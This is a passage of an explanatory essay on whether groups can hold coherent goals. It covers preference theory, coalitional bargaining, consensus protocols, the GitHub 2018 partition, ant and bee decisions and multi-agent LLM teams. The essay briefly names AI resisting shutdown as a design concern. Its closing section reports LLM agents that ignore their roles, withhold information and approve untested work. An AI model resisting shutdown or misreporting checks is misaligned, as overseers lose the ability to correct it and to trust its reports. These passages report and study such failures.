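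One worry is that an agent following Petersen's rule will gradually fill the gaps in its preferences anyway, as each choice commits it a little further. Petersen gives the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but it hasn't come to prefer hay. When the agent meets options it had never thought of, some gaps may close in practice, but Petersen proves that others stay open however many choices it faces. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule does all the filling at the start, when the agent picks its plan. This seems partly right for a firm that draws lots between two plans and sticks to the result. From then on, the firm acts as if it had preferred the plan it drew, though it would have been just as coherent with the other one.

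If Thornley and Petersen are right, a group can have coherent goals without a single utility function, but it must plan ahead, remember the options it has turned down, and have members who keep their promises. This matters for AI safety because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down, and the design would fail if capable systems always filled their gaps.

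### Coalitions with fair procedures

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks that merging everyone's goals into a weighted sum is often a bad idea even when it is possible. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes, each wants as many as possible, and every cake is worth 1 to whoever eats it. If Alice's goals have a weight of 0.51 and Bob's have 0.49, giving Alice all the cakes scores 5.1 and splitting them evenly scores 5, so Bob gets nothing. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cakes, and a tiny bribe could persuade it to give them all to one person.

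A weighted sum also rewards lying, because members usually have to tell each other what they want. Amy could move the firm from York to Leeds by doubling all the utilities she reports.

Ngo therefore suggests that members should bargain over how to make decisions, and choose procedures that give nobody a reason to cheat or leave. His standard example is cutting a cake, where one person cuts and the other chooses. Similarly, Amy or Ben could shortlist two sites and let the other pick one. If Amy makes the list, she should name Leeds and York, because Ben would pick Hull if he could. If Ben makes it, he should name York and Hull, because Amy would pick Leeds. The firm goes to York either way, without anyone reporting a utility or agreeing on a weight. But the procedure doesn't account for how strongly they feel, and would choose York even if both only slightly preferred it to their worst site.

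Ngo calls his view coalitional agency. He thinks that people, companies and countries are all coalitions of smaller agents, which are often coalitions themselves, down to parts that do something as simple as picking up a cup. He sketches how a coalition might work:

- **Beliefs** come from a prediction market, in which members buy and sell bets on what will happen.
- **Plans** go to auction. Members bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward, so they shouldn't bid more than they expect it to bring.
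- **Values** come from a vote in which each option's chance of winning is equal to its share of the votes.

This kind of vote sounds like the random dictator that made countries hard to describe as agents in Jørgensen and colleagues' simulation. But Ngo expects members to make deals before voting. If Amy votes for Leeds and Ben for Hull, each has an expected utility of 5. Both do better by voting for York, which then wins for certain.

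On this view, the prices in the market serve as the coalition's beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals. Ngo admits that the idea is still vague. The risk that members will lie also isn't obviously a reason for a group to avoid weighted sums of utilities, since VCG voting adds up utilities and still removes the incentive to lie.

### Wholes and parts of the same kind

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit (2024) wants a mathematical theory that treats a group and its members as the same kind of object. Voting theory doesn't do this, because it combines people's votes into a decision, which is not an agent. Kulveit wants the theory to describe a company that has its own beliefs, wants its employees to be more loyal, or becomes more agentic by making its employees less agentic. He would also like it to define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He compares the current situation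 to the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers each understood some of the same patterns but had no common mathematics for them.

Some existing work meets part of this demand. Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group and its members alike as agents, but their simple model can't show a conflict between the two. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) combines members' beliefs into a group belief of the same form, and asks whether each member gains by joining. The condition for member *i* is

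E(*W*ᵢ under *i*'s own belief) ≤ E(*W*ᵢ under the group's belief),

where *W*ᵢ is the value that *i* gives each outcome. This compares two expectations, so a member could also "gain" just because the group was more optimistic.

A reviewer of Kulveit's proposal offers a toy model in which two people can each have a goal while the pair has none. Each person chooses heads, tails or a coin toss, and a choice counts as intended if it is the single best one for some set of beliefs and goals. If both toss a coin, each may have intended it, for example because each thinks the other could guess and exploit a fixed choice. But a pair of coin tosses could never be the single best option for one agent controlling both people, because some definite result would be at least as good. If they choose heads and tails outright, the pair can have a goal too.

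### Would a coalition last?

Ngo's critics doubt that coalitions are an alternative to utility maximisers. One points out that the cake example depends on every cake being worth the same. If each extra cake is worth less than the one before, maximising an equally weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities means dividing the cakes evenly. Even in the original case, Alice and Bob might both agree beforehand to give all the cake to whoever turns out to be easier to supply, because each expects more cake that way. Ngo accepts this but thinks such a deal would be fragile. Both have a reason to lie about how easy they are to supply, and whoever learns that they will get nothing has a reason to break the agreement.

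Another critic argues that if a merger leaves no way to make both sides better off, it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, perhaps with the weights chosen by a coin toss. Ngo agrees that a plan covering every situation could be optimal. But real parties can't foresee every situation, so they need procedures that also work for problems they haven't thought of.

Coalitions may also be unstable, since their members could pick a leader at random and obey. Ngo replies that this would be wasteful, because it would give Amy and Ben an expected utility of 5 each, less than the 6 and 7 they would get from York. He admits that coalitions can collapse, just as countries sometimes become dictatorships, but says dictatorships tend to fall behind other countries. A critic answers that democracies have been dominant only since about the eighteenth century, and may lose their advantage once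 AI can do most human work.

The most basic objection is that a coalition is useful only as an approximation to an agent with one set of beliefs and goals. Ngo thinks the two would become the same at the limit of perfect rationality, but he expects even AI systems far more capable than people to fall short of it. Short of that limit, an agent benefits from having parts that think differently. One part may propose a clever plan, and another may find no flaw in its reasoning but still reject it because plans like that usually fail. For Ngo, the goals of a realistic group are only as coherent as the procedure that produces them, and a firm may be better off with some internal disagreement than with one utility function that leaves out what half its departments know.

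## How communication holds a collective together, and how it breaks down

The votes, contracts and auctions that might give a group a coherent goal work only if its members receive one another's messages. Sandberg describes communication inside a borganism with two variables, bandwidth and topology (the pattern of links between units). He includes depth as well as quantity in bandwidth, because speech gives access only to the surface of another mind, while a direct link might show its mental imagery.

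### How much bandwidth a shared mind might need

Sandberg estimates that speech and body language carry 10 to 100 bits a second. He puts the theoretical capacity of the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres, at about 10¹⁰ bits a second. Two people talking at 100 bits a second would need more than three years to exchange what the corpus callosum could carry in one second. His upper limit, for units connected as densely as the inside of a single brain, is 10¹⁸ bits a second.

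These are rough guesses, accurate at best to the nearest power of ten. Sandberg suggests that units might need about 10¹⁰ bits a second to be parts of the same mind, because the brain's hemispheres have a link of that capacity and normally act as one. But this example shows at most that such a bandwidth is enough, not that it is necessary. The hemispheres may use only a fraction of the capacity, and Sandberg notes that some researchers put the bandwidth of conscious thought at about 100 bits a second.

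Each unit also has to make sense of what it receives. The brain's two hemispheres develop together from the start, and Sandberg expects that units that grow up linked would fit into a borganism much better than outsiders who join later.

### Which units to link

The simplest topology joins every unit to every other. With *N* units this takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 links, so doubling the units roughly quadruples the links.

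A hypercube needs far fewer links. Each of 1,024 units has its own label of ten binary digits, such as 0110100111, and two units are linked if their labels differ in exactly one digit. Each unit has ten links, and a message can reach any other unit in at most ten steps by changing one digit at a time. A hierarchy needs even fewer links. In the table's hierarchy, each supervisor has two direct subordinates, with one extra unit at the bottom.

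| Topology for 1,024 units | Links | Longest route |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit joined to every other | 523,776 | 1 step |
| Hypercube | 5,120 | 10 steps |
| Hierarchy | 1,023 | 19 steps |

The hierarchy overloads its top unit. If every unit sends one message a second to another unit at random, about half of these messages, roughly 500 a second, have to pass through the top unit to reach the other side of the hierarchy. In the hypercube, the average route takes about five steps, so each unit passes on only about four messages a second for others.

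Units can reduce the amount of information the top level has to handle by sending up summaries instead of details. Sandberg imagines groups of units forming "meta-individuals", which combine into larger ones and exchange only abstract information at the higher levels. But summaries lose information. The company that chose Hull over York did so because its sales department had combined its managers' preferences before passing them on.

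The best pattern also depends on the task. Sandberg suggests small, possibly temporary groups for problems that a borganism can divide up, and high-bandwidth links for those it can't. A borganism might also have one dense cluster that plans and another that carries out the plans, with a thinner link between them.

### A best size

Links take time to maintain. Sandberg argues that if units have to stop working to keep up with one another, there is a best size, beyond which adding units reduces the total amount of work. He gives no formula, but a simple model illustrates the idea. Suppose every unit has a link to every other, each link takes up 1% of a unit's time, and a unit working alone does one job a day. Together, *N* units do

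*N*(1 − 0.01(*N* − 1))

jobs a day. Ten units do 9.1 jobs, and 50 do 25.5. A 51st unit adds nothing, and after that the total falls. A hundred units do one job between them, and 101 do none, because they spend all their time communicating.

The 1% figure is invented, and the best size depends heavily on it. At 0.1%, the best size would be about 500. The model also assumes that communication never makes anyone better at their job, which would remove most of the reason for having a collective. It covers only collectives in which every unit is linked to every other. In a hypercube with the same communication time per link, 1,024 units would each spend 10% of their time communicating and together do about 920 jobs a day, or somewhat fewer if relaying messages took extra time.

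### Who organises the links

A collective that faces different kinds of problems may need to rearrange its links, and Sandberg asks which part of it should do this. A coordinating unit like the Borg Queen in *Star Trek: First Contact* could do it, or units could adjust their own links, either through a market or by following local rules. Sandberg also allows for mixtures of these approaches.

A coordinator can see the whole pattern and quickly settle a dispute between two units. But it has to collect information from everyone, so it can become a bottleneck, and the others may be unable to proceed if it fails.

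In a market, units bid for bandwidth, and the price rises where links are scarce, so no unit needs an overview of the network. But the units with the most to spend get the bandwidth, whether or not their messages matter most.

A local rule might keep the links that carry a lot of traffic and drop the rest. This takes few resources and doesn't depend on any one unit. But two groups that rarely communicate could lose contact completely, even if each holds information that the other will need later.

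### Delay over distance

Distance sets a minimum delay before a message starts to arrive, because no signal travels faster than light (about 300,000 km a second). More bandwidth doesn't shorten that delay. The last column shows how long a decision would take if it needed 1,000 round trips and the units needed no time to think.

| Distance between units | Delay one way | 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
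| 1 km | 3 millionths of a second | 0.007 seconds |
| Halfway round the Earth | 0.07 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 43 minutes |
| Earth to Mars, at its closest | 3 minutes | 4 days |
| Earth to Mars, at its farthest | 22 minutes | 1 month |
| The Sun to the nearest other star | 4.25 years | 8,500 years |

A collective spread over such distances would probably do most of its thinking locally. In his mailing-list post, Sandberg imagines small, fast and less intelligent minds that combine into larger, slower and more powerful ones. A group on Mars could settle a question before anyone on Earth had heard of it.

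Slow thought can be good enough for some jobs. Sandberg mentions the dog-like pack minds in Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, whose members think together by ultrasound. A pack strung out in a line thinks slowly and is rather dim, but it can still pass an alarm quickly from one end to the other, so such packs serve as sentries.

### When a collective splits

Links can also fail completely and divide a collective into groups that can't reach each other, which engineers call a partition. Suppose Amy works in Leeds and Ben in Hull, and either can sell their firm's last machine. The phone line fails, and a customer asks Ben whether the machine is still for sale. Ben can't tell whether Amy has just sold it. If he answers, he may be wrong, and if he waits for the line to come back, the customer gets no answer.

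This is the idea behind the CAP theorem, named after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, state it for a service that stores a value on several servers. If messages between the servers can fail, the service can't guarantee both that every request gets a response and that the responses match what a single central server could have given. If there is no limit on how long a message can take, the problem arises even without a partition, because Ben can't tell a slow line from a dead one. Researchers already knew of this trade-off in the 1970s, according to *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015).

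Gilbert and Lynch note that designers often divide a system into parts that handle the trade-off differently. While the line is down, Amy and Ben could both keep answering questions about opening hours but stop selling machines.

GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) shows how much damage a short partition can do. Maintenance work at GitHub, which hosts software code, disconnected its main data centre on the US East Coast from its network hub for 43 seconds. The coordinating programs that could still reach one another formed a majority and put the West Coast databases in charge. But the East Coast databases had accepted several seconds of changes that never reached the West Coast. When the connection returned, users' new changes went to the West Coast, so each coast held changes that the other lacked.

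By the time engineers were working out how to switch back, databases on the West Coast had accepted nearly 40 minutes of changes, so switching was no longer safe. GitHub chose to protect its data even though service would suffer. Many programs in the East couldn't cope with the delay of sending most database requests across the country. The service stayed degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the break itself. One of the busiest groups of databases had 954 changes to reconcile. The coordinating software had behaved as configured, and GitHub planned to stop it from moving control between regions.

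### Losing the central unit

The easiest way to avoid conflicting decisions is to let one unit make every decision. But *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) points out that if that unit fails, the collective can't make any further progress.

His method, Paxos, relies on majorities instead. A proposal is adopted when more than half of the units accept it. Before proposing a value, a unit must ask a majority of the units which values they have already accepted. If they have accepted any, it must propose the latest of those. Any two majorities share at least one unit, so every later majority includes a unit with a record of the earlier decision, which prevents an accidental reversal. If a partition divides five units into groups of three and two, the group of three can continue, but the group of two has to wait.

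*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, a similar method in which an elected leader handles all requests. If the other servers receive no messages from the leader for a certain time, they hold an election. A group of five servers can keep working after losing any two.

Ongaro and Ousterhout repeatedly crashed the leader of a group of five servers and measured how long the others took to elect a new one. When every server waited exactly 150 milliseconds before standing for election, the election took more than 10 seconds, because several servers stood at once and split the vote. When each server waited a random time between 150 and 155 milliseconds, they were less likely to stand at once, and the median election time fell to 287 milliseconds.

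### Units that send false messages

Paxos and Raft assume that units may crash but never lie. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), consider units that may send different messages to different recipients, because of a fault or on purpose. In their story, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of these generals may be traitors. They want a procedure that meets two conditions:

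- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

Three generals can't guarantee this if one may be a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. There are two possibilities:

- Lieutenant 2 is lying, and the loyal commander ordered both to attack. Lieutenant 1 must then attack.
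- The commander is the traitor and gave them different orders. Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who receives an order to retreat must always retreat. So if the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, and each tells the other two what he received. Each lieutenant then follows the majority of his three versions, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant lies, each of the two loyal ones still has two correct versions out of three. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three versions, so they act alike.

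A collective needs at least 3*f* + 1 units to withstand *f* liars when messages carry no signatures. If six units could withstand two liars, for example, three generals could each play the part of two units, and a single traitor among them would control only two of the six. The three generals could then withstand one traitor, which is impossible without signatures.

So 1,024 units could withstand at most 341 liars, and the number of messages rises steeply with the number of possible liars. Using the fewest units possible in each case, the procedure takes 9 messages to pass on one order when there may be one liar, 156 when there may be two, and 3,609 when there may be three.

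Protecting against liars also makes it harder to save links, since the basic procedure requires every unit to communicate directly with every other. Lamport and colleagues extend it to sparser networks, but to tolerate *f* liars, each unit then needs 3*f* neighbours with separate routes to the rest. In a hypercube of 1,024 units, each unit has ten neighbours, so this version would protect against only three liars. They mention another method that needs fewer links, but no method could help an honest unit whose ten neighbours all lie and can forge messages.

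Signatures that nobody can forge make the problem much easier. If the commander signs one order to attack and another to retreat, the lieutenants can compare the two orders, see that he is a traitor, and follow a rule they agreed on beforehand. This works with any number of liars, as long as the honest units can reach one another without going through a liar.

The procedure ensures that honest units use the same information, but it doesn't ensure that the information is true. If a faulty radar gives every unit the same wrong reading, they will all agree on it. Good links can also spread an error to every unit quickly.

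### Why agreement can take forever

Even honest units may never agree. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson consider units that each start with a 0 or a 1 and must all settle on one of these values. Every message arrives exactly once, but it may take any length of time. The units have no shared clock and can't tell whether a silent unit has crashed or is just slow. They follow fixed rules, with no random choices. Fischer and colleagues prove that if even one unit may crash, no procedure can guarantee a decision unless it allows conflicting decisions or always gives the same answer, whatever the starting values.

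The proof first shows that the starting values can't always settle the result. Suppose they did. We could then take starting values that lead to 0 and change them, one unit at a time, into values that lead to 1. At some step, changing a single unit's value would change the result. But that unit might crash before sending anything. The others would then have the same information whichever value it had, so they would have to make the same decision. So for at least one set of starting values, the result also depends on how quickly the units act and their messages arrive.

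Fischer and colleagues then show that some pattern of delays can always keep the result undecided a little longer, even though every message eventually arrives. The units can therefore run forever without deciding, even if none of them crashes.

Paxos can get stuck when two units keep blocking each other's proposals. One unit prepares proposal 1, but before the others accept it, a second unit prepares proposal 2, which makes them ignore proposal 1. The first unit then prepares proposal 3, which blocks proposal 2, and so on. Choosing a single unit to make proposals would end this, but Lamport notes that a reliable way of choosing one must use either randomness or real time.

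Practical systems therefore use methods that the theorem's assumptions exclude. They treat a unit as dead if it stays silent for too long, or they make random choices, as Raft does with its waiting times. A silent unit may still be running, as GitHub's main data centre was when the other programs replaced it. Paxos and Raft are designed so that wrongly treating a unit as dead can delay a decision but can't produce two conflicting ones.

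To agree, systems like these need only a period in which messages arrive on time. Gilbert and Lynch report that once such a period begins, the units can agree within *f* + 2 rounds of messages, where *f* is the maximum number that may crash, provided that fewer than half of them crash. So the theorem rules out guaranteed agreement under the worst possible delays, but it doesn't mean that real collectives will usually fail to agree.

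### Holding one goal at one time

A collective can use these methods to make its units adopt the same goals in the same order. If the units record each new goal in a numbered list, as Raft does with commands, they will never disagree about which goal is number 7, but some may still be acting on number 6. During GitHub's recovery, dozens of database copies were hours behind, so users saw inconsistent information.

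Switching goals at exactly the same moment is harder. Two generals on separate hills will win only if they attack together, and the enemy may capture their messenger. After the first general sends a plan, he doesn't know whether it has arrived. The second general can send a confirmation, but then he doesn't know whether that has arrived, and the same is true of every further message.

In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) prove that a joint attack can be guaranteed only if the attack is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows about it, and so on without end. They also prove that no number of messages can create this common knowledge if delivery is uncertain.

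The generals can still make failure rare. If the first general sends six messengers and attacks regardless, and each messenger independently has a one-in-ten chance of capture, the second general will miss the plan only one time in a million. A collective that can survive an occasional mismatch could change its goals in the same way.

The collective also needs a rule for partitions, when broken links split it into separate groups. If only a group with a majority of the units may change the goal, smaller groups must keep the old one or stop acting. If the collective splits into three equal groups, none can change the goal until the links return. If every group may choose for itself, the units can keep acting, but they may no longer have one goal.

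A collective avoids much of this trouble if its goal never changes. According to *Common knowledge revisited*, unreliable communication can't create common knowledge that wouldn't have existed without any communication. Units that all start with the same goal, and know this about one another, can keep it without sending messages, although they may still need to coordinate how they pursue it.

But even perfect agreement doesn't make a goal coherent. If the three judges in the contract case stored their majority findings with Raft, every server would hold the same contradictory findings.

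## What experiments on ants, people and AI agents show

Biologists can test a collective's coherence directly in ants by offering the same choice to a whole colony and to a single worker, then seeing which is more consistent. Many of these experiments use *Temnothorax*, ants whose colonies live in cavities as small as an acorn. When the experimenter destroys the nest, the colony has to choose a new one.

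In *Ants more rational than humans* (2009), the biologist Stephen Pratt explains that "rational" here means only having consistent preferences. A colony that always preferred the worse of two nests would be rational by this standard, although it would perform badly.

### Colonies that ignore decoys

A decoy is a poor option that changes how people see the better ones. Suppose a shopper can't decide between a cheap, slow printer and an expensive, fast one. The shop then adds a third, which is as slow as the cheap one but costs more. Nobody should buy it, but it makes the cheap printer look like a bargain, so the shopper buys the cheap one. A utility function gives each printer a number that doesn't depend on what else is on the shelf, so it can't explain why adding the third printer changed the shopper's choice.

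Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, tested whether decoys change which nest an ant colony chooses. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, they gave 26 colonies a choice between a dark nest with a large entrance and a bright nest with a small one. These ants like darkness and small entrances, so each nest had one advantage, and the colonies split roughly evenly. The researchers then added decoys, each worse than one of the two nests but not clearly worse than the other, and the colonies' preferences didn't shift.

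An even split makes this a sensitive test, since a decoy should easily sway a nearly indifferent colony. But 26 colonies is a small sample. If each colony chose once, chance alone would typically shift the result by about 10 percentage points, enough to hide a weak decoy effect.

*Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011) also tested lone ants, which made the result more convincing. A decoy changed lone ants' preference between two nests, while colonies stayed consistent. This is the opposite of the contract case, where each judge was consistent but the court was not.

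### How a colony compares nests that few ants compare

Scouts leave the ruined nest to search for a new one. A scout that finds a suitable site returns and leads a nestmate to it. The nestmate inspects the site and may fetch others. Better sites attract recruits faster. Once enough ants have gathered at one site, the scouts start carrying the rest of the colony there.

A scout doesn't need to compare sites for this to work. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, showed in simulations that it is enough for each scout to recruit others if a site is good enough and otherwise keep searching. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes further work suggesting that ants differ in what they count as good enough. This helps the colony, because a mediocre site satisfies only the least demanding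 ants, while a good one satisfies nearly all of them.

In an experiment at the University of Bristol, ant colonies had to choose between a nearby nest and a better one farther away. Few ants went back and forth between the two before choosing. But 41% of the ants that found the near nest first later switched to the far one, and only 3% switched in the other direction. The colonies ended up in the better nest.

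A made-up example shows why a decoy has little effect on this process. Suppose 60% of the ants that visit nest A accept it, 30% of visitors to nest B accept that one, and ants that reject a nest go on searching at random. A then gets two-thirds of the ants and B gets one-third. If we add a decoy that only 10% of visitors accept, A gets 60%, B gets 30% and the decoy gets 10%. The decoy takes a few ants from each nest, but A still has twice as many as B. An ant that visited all three and remembered them could notice that A is better than the decoy in every way, and that kind of comparison misleads lone ants.

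The example leaves out recruitment, which can make colonies inconsistent in a different way. Each recruit may bring more recruits, so a site that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) models groups that decide by this kind of positive feedback. In the model, the feedback strength that makes a group most likely to pick the best option depends on the number of options. A group whose feedback suits two options may therefore show different preferences when it has five. So the colonies' resistance to decoys doesn't mean that they will stay consistent whenever the number of options changes.

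### More options and faster decisions

Ant colonies also handle many options better than lone ants do. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018) summarises experiments in which lone ants usually picked the better of two nests. When there were four good and four poor nests, lone ants' choices became much closer to random, while colonies did as well as they had with two. A lone ant has to inspect many of the eight nests herself, whereas each ant in a colony inspects only a few.

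Sasaki and his co-authors then timed decisions to find out how colonies and lone ants make them. They compared two models that biologists had developed for animals with backbones:

- **Tug of war.** The chooser weighs the options against each other and acts once one is far enough ahead. A second option slows the decision down.
- **Horse race.** Evidence for each option builds up separately, and the option that first reaches a fixed level wins. A second option speeds the decision up, because whichever is slower never gets to finish.

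Lone ants took longer to choose between a good nest and a poor one than to accept a single nest, as a tug-of-war model predicts. Colonies were faster when they had a choice, as a horse-race model predicts. Both differences were only just statistically significant (p = 0.04 for each), and neither model fitted perfectly. But *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* cites other work with a similar contrast, in which lone ants decided more slowly when two nests were alike and colonies decided faster.

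In the timing experiment, lone ants picked the poor nest about 16% of the time and colonies about 18%, so colonies were no more accurate, even though they reached their decisions in a different way.

Ant colonies are sometimes less accurate than lone ants. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) had ants choose the darker of two nests and varied how much the nests differed. Colonies did better when the difference was small, but lone ants did better when it was large. On the easiest choices, according to National Geographic, lone ants were right 90% of the time, while colonies never got above 80%. Recruitment probably explains this, since a few early mistakes can attract followers before other ants find the darker nest. Colonies' resistance to decoys therefore doesn't make them more accurate than lone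 ants at every level of difficulty.

Another reason to be cautious about these comparisons is that worker ants rarely choose a nest alone and did not evolve to live on their own. A lone ant's mistakes may show how badly a part of the colony works when separated from the rest, much as one department of a firm might do badly if it had to run the whole business.

### How honeybees break a tie

A honeybee swarm also has to choose a home, but a tie is more dangerous for it. The swarm hangs from a branch while scouts search for cavities. A scout that finds a good one returns and dances to tell other bees where it is. If two cavities are equally good, both groups of dancers may keep attracting recruits, and the swarm could hang there undecided.

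In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2012), Seeley and colleagues gave swarms two identical nest boxes and marked the scouts at each box with a different colour of paint. They watched for the stop signal, a short buzz that a bee makes while butting her head against a dancer. A dancer that receives enough of them stops dancing. Most of the signals a dancer received came from scouts that had visited the other box.

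Suppose 60 bees are dancing for box A and 40 for box B, and each dancer silences one in 200 of the dancers for the other box. The 60 dancers for A silence 30% of the dancers for B, leaving 28. The 40 dancers for B silence 20% of the dancers for A, leaving 48. A's lead grows from 1.5 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1, and it keeps growing as the process repeats. If bees silenced dancers regardless of which box they danced for, each side would lose the same percentage and the ratio would stay at 1.5 to 1. In a mathematical model by Seeley and colleagues, which also includes recruitment, signals aimed at the other side can break a deadlock between equal sites.

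The stop signals helped the swarm settle on one destination instead of two. They couldn't help it make a better choice, because the boxes were identical. A swarm must agree on a destination to move at all, but it could agree just as fully on a bad one, such as a leaky box.

### Carrying a T through a maze

Ants and people can both carry large objects in groups, so researchers can give them the same problem. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (2025), Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues had both move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The T fits through only after a sequence of turns, and the most obvious first move is wrong.

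In the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), ants and people moved a load through mazes scaled to their size. Both worked alone and in groups, with about seven or about 80 ants to a group, and six to nine or 26 people. The ants mistook the load for food and were trying to bring it home. Some human groups were not allowed to talk or gesture, and wore masks and sunglasses to hide their faces. They could communicate only by pulling on the load, which is mainly how the ants communicated during the task.

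The blogger Marco Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, gives approximate success rates:

| Solver | Share that solved the puzzle |
|---|---|
| One ant | Very few |
| About 7 ants | About half, eventually |
| About 80 ants | All, eventually |
| One person | 60% within 13 attempts |
| People in a silent group | 17% within 13 attempts |
| People in a talking group | 75% within 13 attempts |

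The rates for ants and people use different limits, so comparing them doesn't show which species did better. People did better on average, although the best ant groups beat the worst human groups. More interestingly, ants improved greatly in larger groups, while people who couldn't talk did much worse together than alone.

Dreyer and colleagues explain the ants' improvement with a simple model. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving. A newcomer supplies about a seventh of the pull in a group of seven, enough to turn the load easily, but only about an eightieth in a group of 80, so the larger group's load keeps its direction. This steady motion works as a short-term memory that no single ant has, and when the load hits a wall, it slides along until it reaches an opening.

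The large group's persistence is a small-scale case of coherence over time. Small groups keep changing direction and get stuck in dead ends, even though every ant in them wants to go to the nest. But the large group doesn't understand the puzzle either, and would probably be just as persistent in a maze where sliding along the wall led nowhere.

People in the silent groups agreed quickly. The first few to pull set the direction by something like a majority vote, and the others soon followed. But each person seems to have pulled towards the move they expected others to choose, even if they privately thought another was better. As a result, the group kept trying obvious moves. They may also have struggled because people standing around a large object couldn't see the whole maze.

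Groups that could talk often discussed a move for tens of seconds before making it. This removed most of the disadvantage, but they did only slightly better than the average person, and the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that they didn't match the best individuals. So they failed the test of collective intelligence that requires a group to beat its best member, which the large ant groups easily passed. Giancotti points out that people in the experiment had no paper, no training and little time to reflect, and that real organisations rely on all three.

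*Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* comes closer to testing for a goal. In 18 trials, ants had to carry a large piece of food through a narrow corridor filled with 70 to 75 beads. The food would not fit until they had removed most of the beads. In other trials, the researchers replaced the food with crumbs that one ant could carry, or left the corridor empty. The paper describes the clearing as goal-directed behaviour that emerges from the group, because the ants clear obstacles ahead of the load, on the side towards the nest. Ludwig would ask whether a rule that each ant follows near food could produce the same result. If researchers moved the nest entrance and the ants then cleared the path to its new position, treating the group as an agent that wants the food at home would at least predict its behaviour well.

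### Are some groups of people generally more capable?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor of general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley and colleagues tested whether groups have such a factor too. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiation. One factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in the groups' scores and predicted how well they did on a further, more complex task.

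This factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence or to that of the most intelligent member. It was more closely related to how well members read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation. Groups with more women also scored higher, apparently because the women were better at reading emotions.

Other researchers disputed almost every part of this. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The structure of group task performance*, reanalysed data from the early studies and concluded that a general factor explained little of the performance on many of the tasks. They also used simulations to show that a false factor could arise if a few groups make no effort, because those groups do badly at every task and so make all the scores seem to rise and fall together.

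Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, ran three studies with 312 people. They found that groups differed in general ability, but the members' own intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences. Neither turn-taking nor the number of women had the effect that Woolley and colleagues had reported.

The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found a general factor, and how members worked together predicted that factor better than their individual skills did. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check, but it has far more data than the factor's critics had. Some general factor now seems more likely than not to exist, though it is less clear how much of it comes from having clever members.

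Even if the factor is real, it measures performance. The experimenters choose every task and mark every answer, so the groups never have to form a goal or keep one. A board could score highly on all of these tasks, yet its votes could still form a cycle over Leeds, York and Hull, and it might carry out each of its contradictory decisions faster than other boards would.

### Teams of AI agents

AI developers build teams from several copies of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Each copy gets a role, such as planner, programmer or tester, and the copies send each other messages. These teams often fail, even though their members all have the same assignment and so start with more agreement about what to do than most human groups.

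Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied records of such teams at work on programming, mathematics and other tasks. Human experts read a sample and sorted what went wrong into 14 kinds of failure. The researchers then used a language model to label a larger set of more than 1,600 records from seven systems. They put the failures into three groups:

- **Poor design.** Agents ignored their instructions or roles, repeated steps, or didn't know when to stop. This accounted for a little over two-fifths of the failures.
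- **Poor coordination.** Agents withheld information, ignored one another or drifted away from the task. This accounted for about a third.
- **Poor checking.** The team stopped too early or approved bad work. This accounted for a little over a fifth.

In one example of poor coordination, an agent had the information that a login required a phone number as the username but didn't pass it to the agent trying to log in. In an example of poor checking, a team approved a chess program it had written after confirming that the code ran, without testing whether the program followed the rules of chess.

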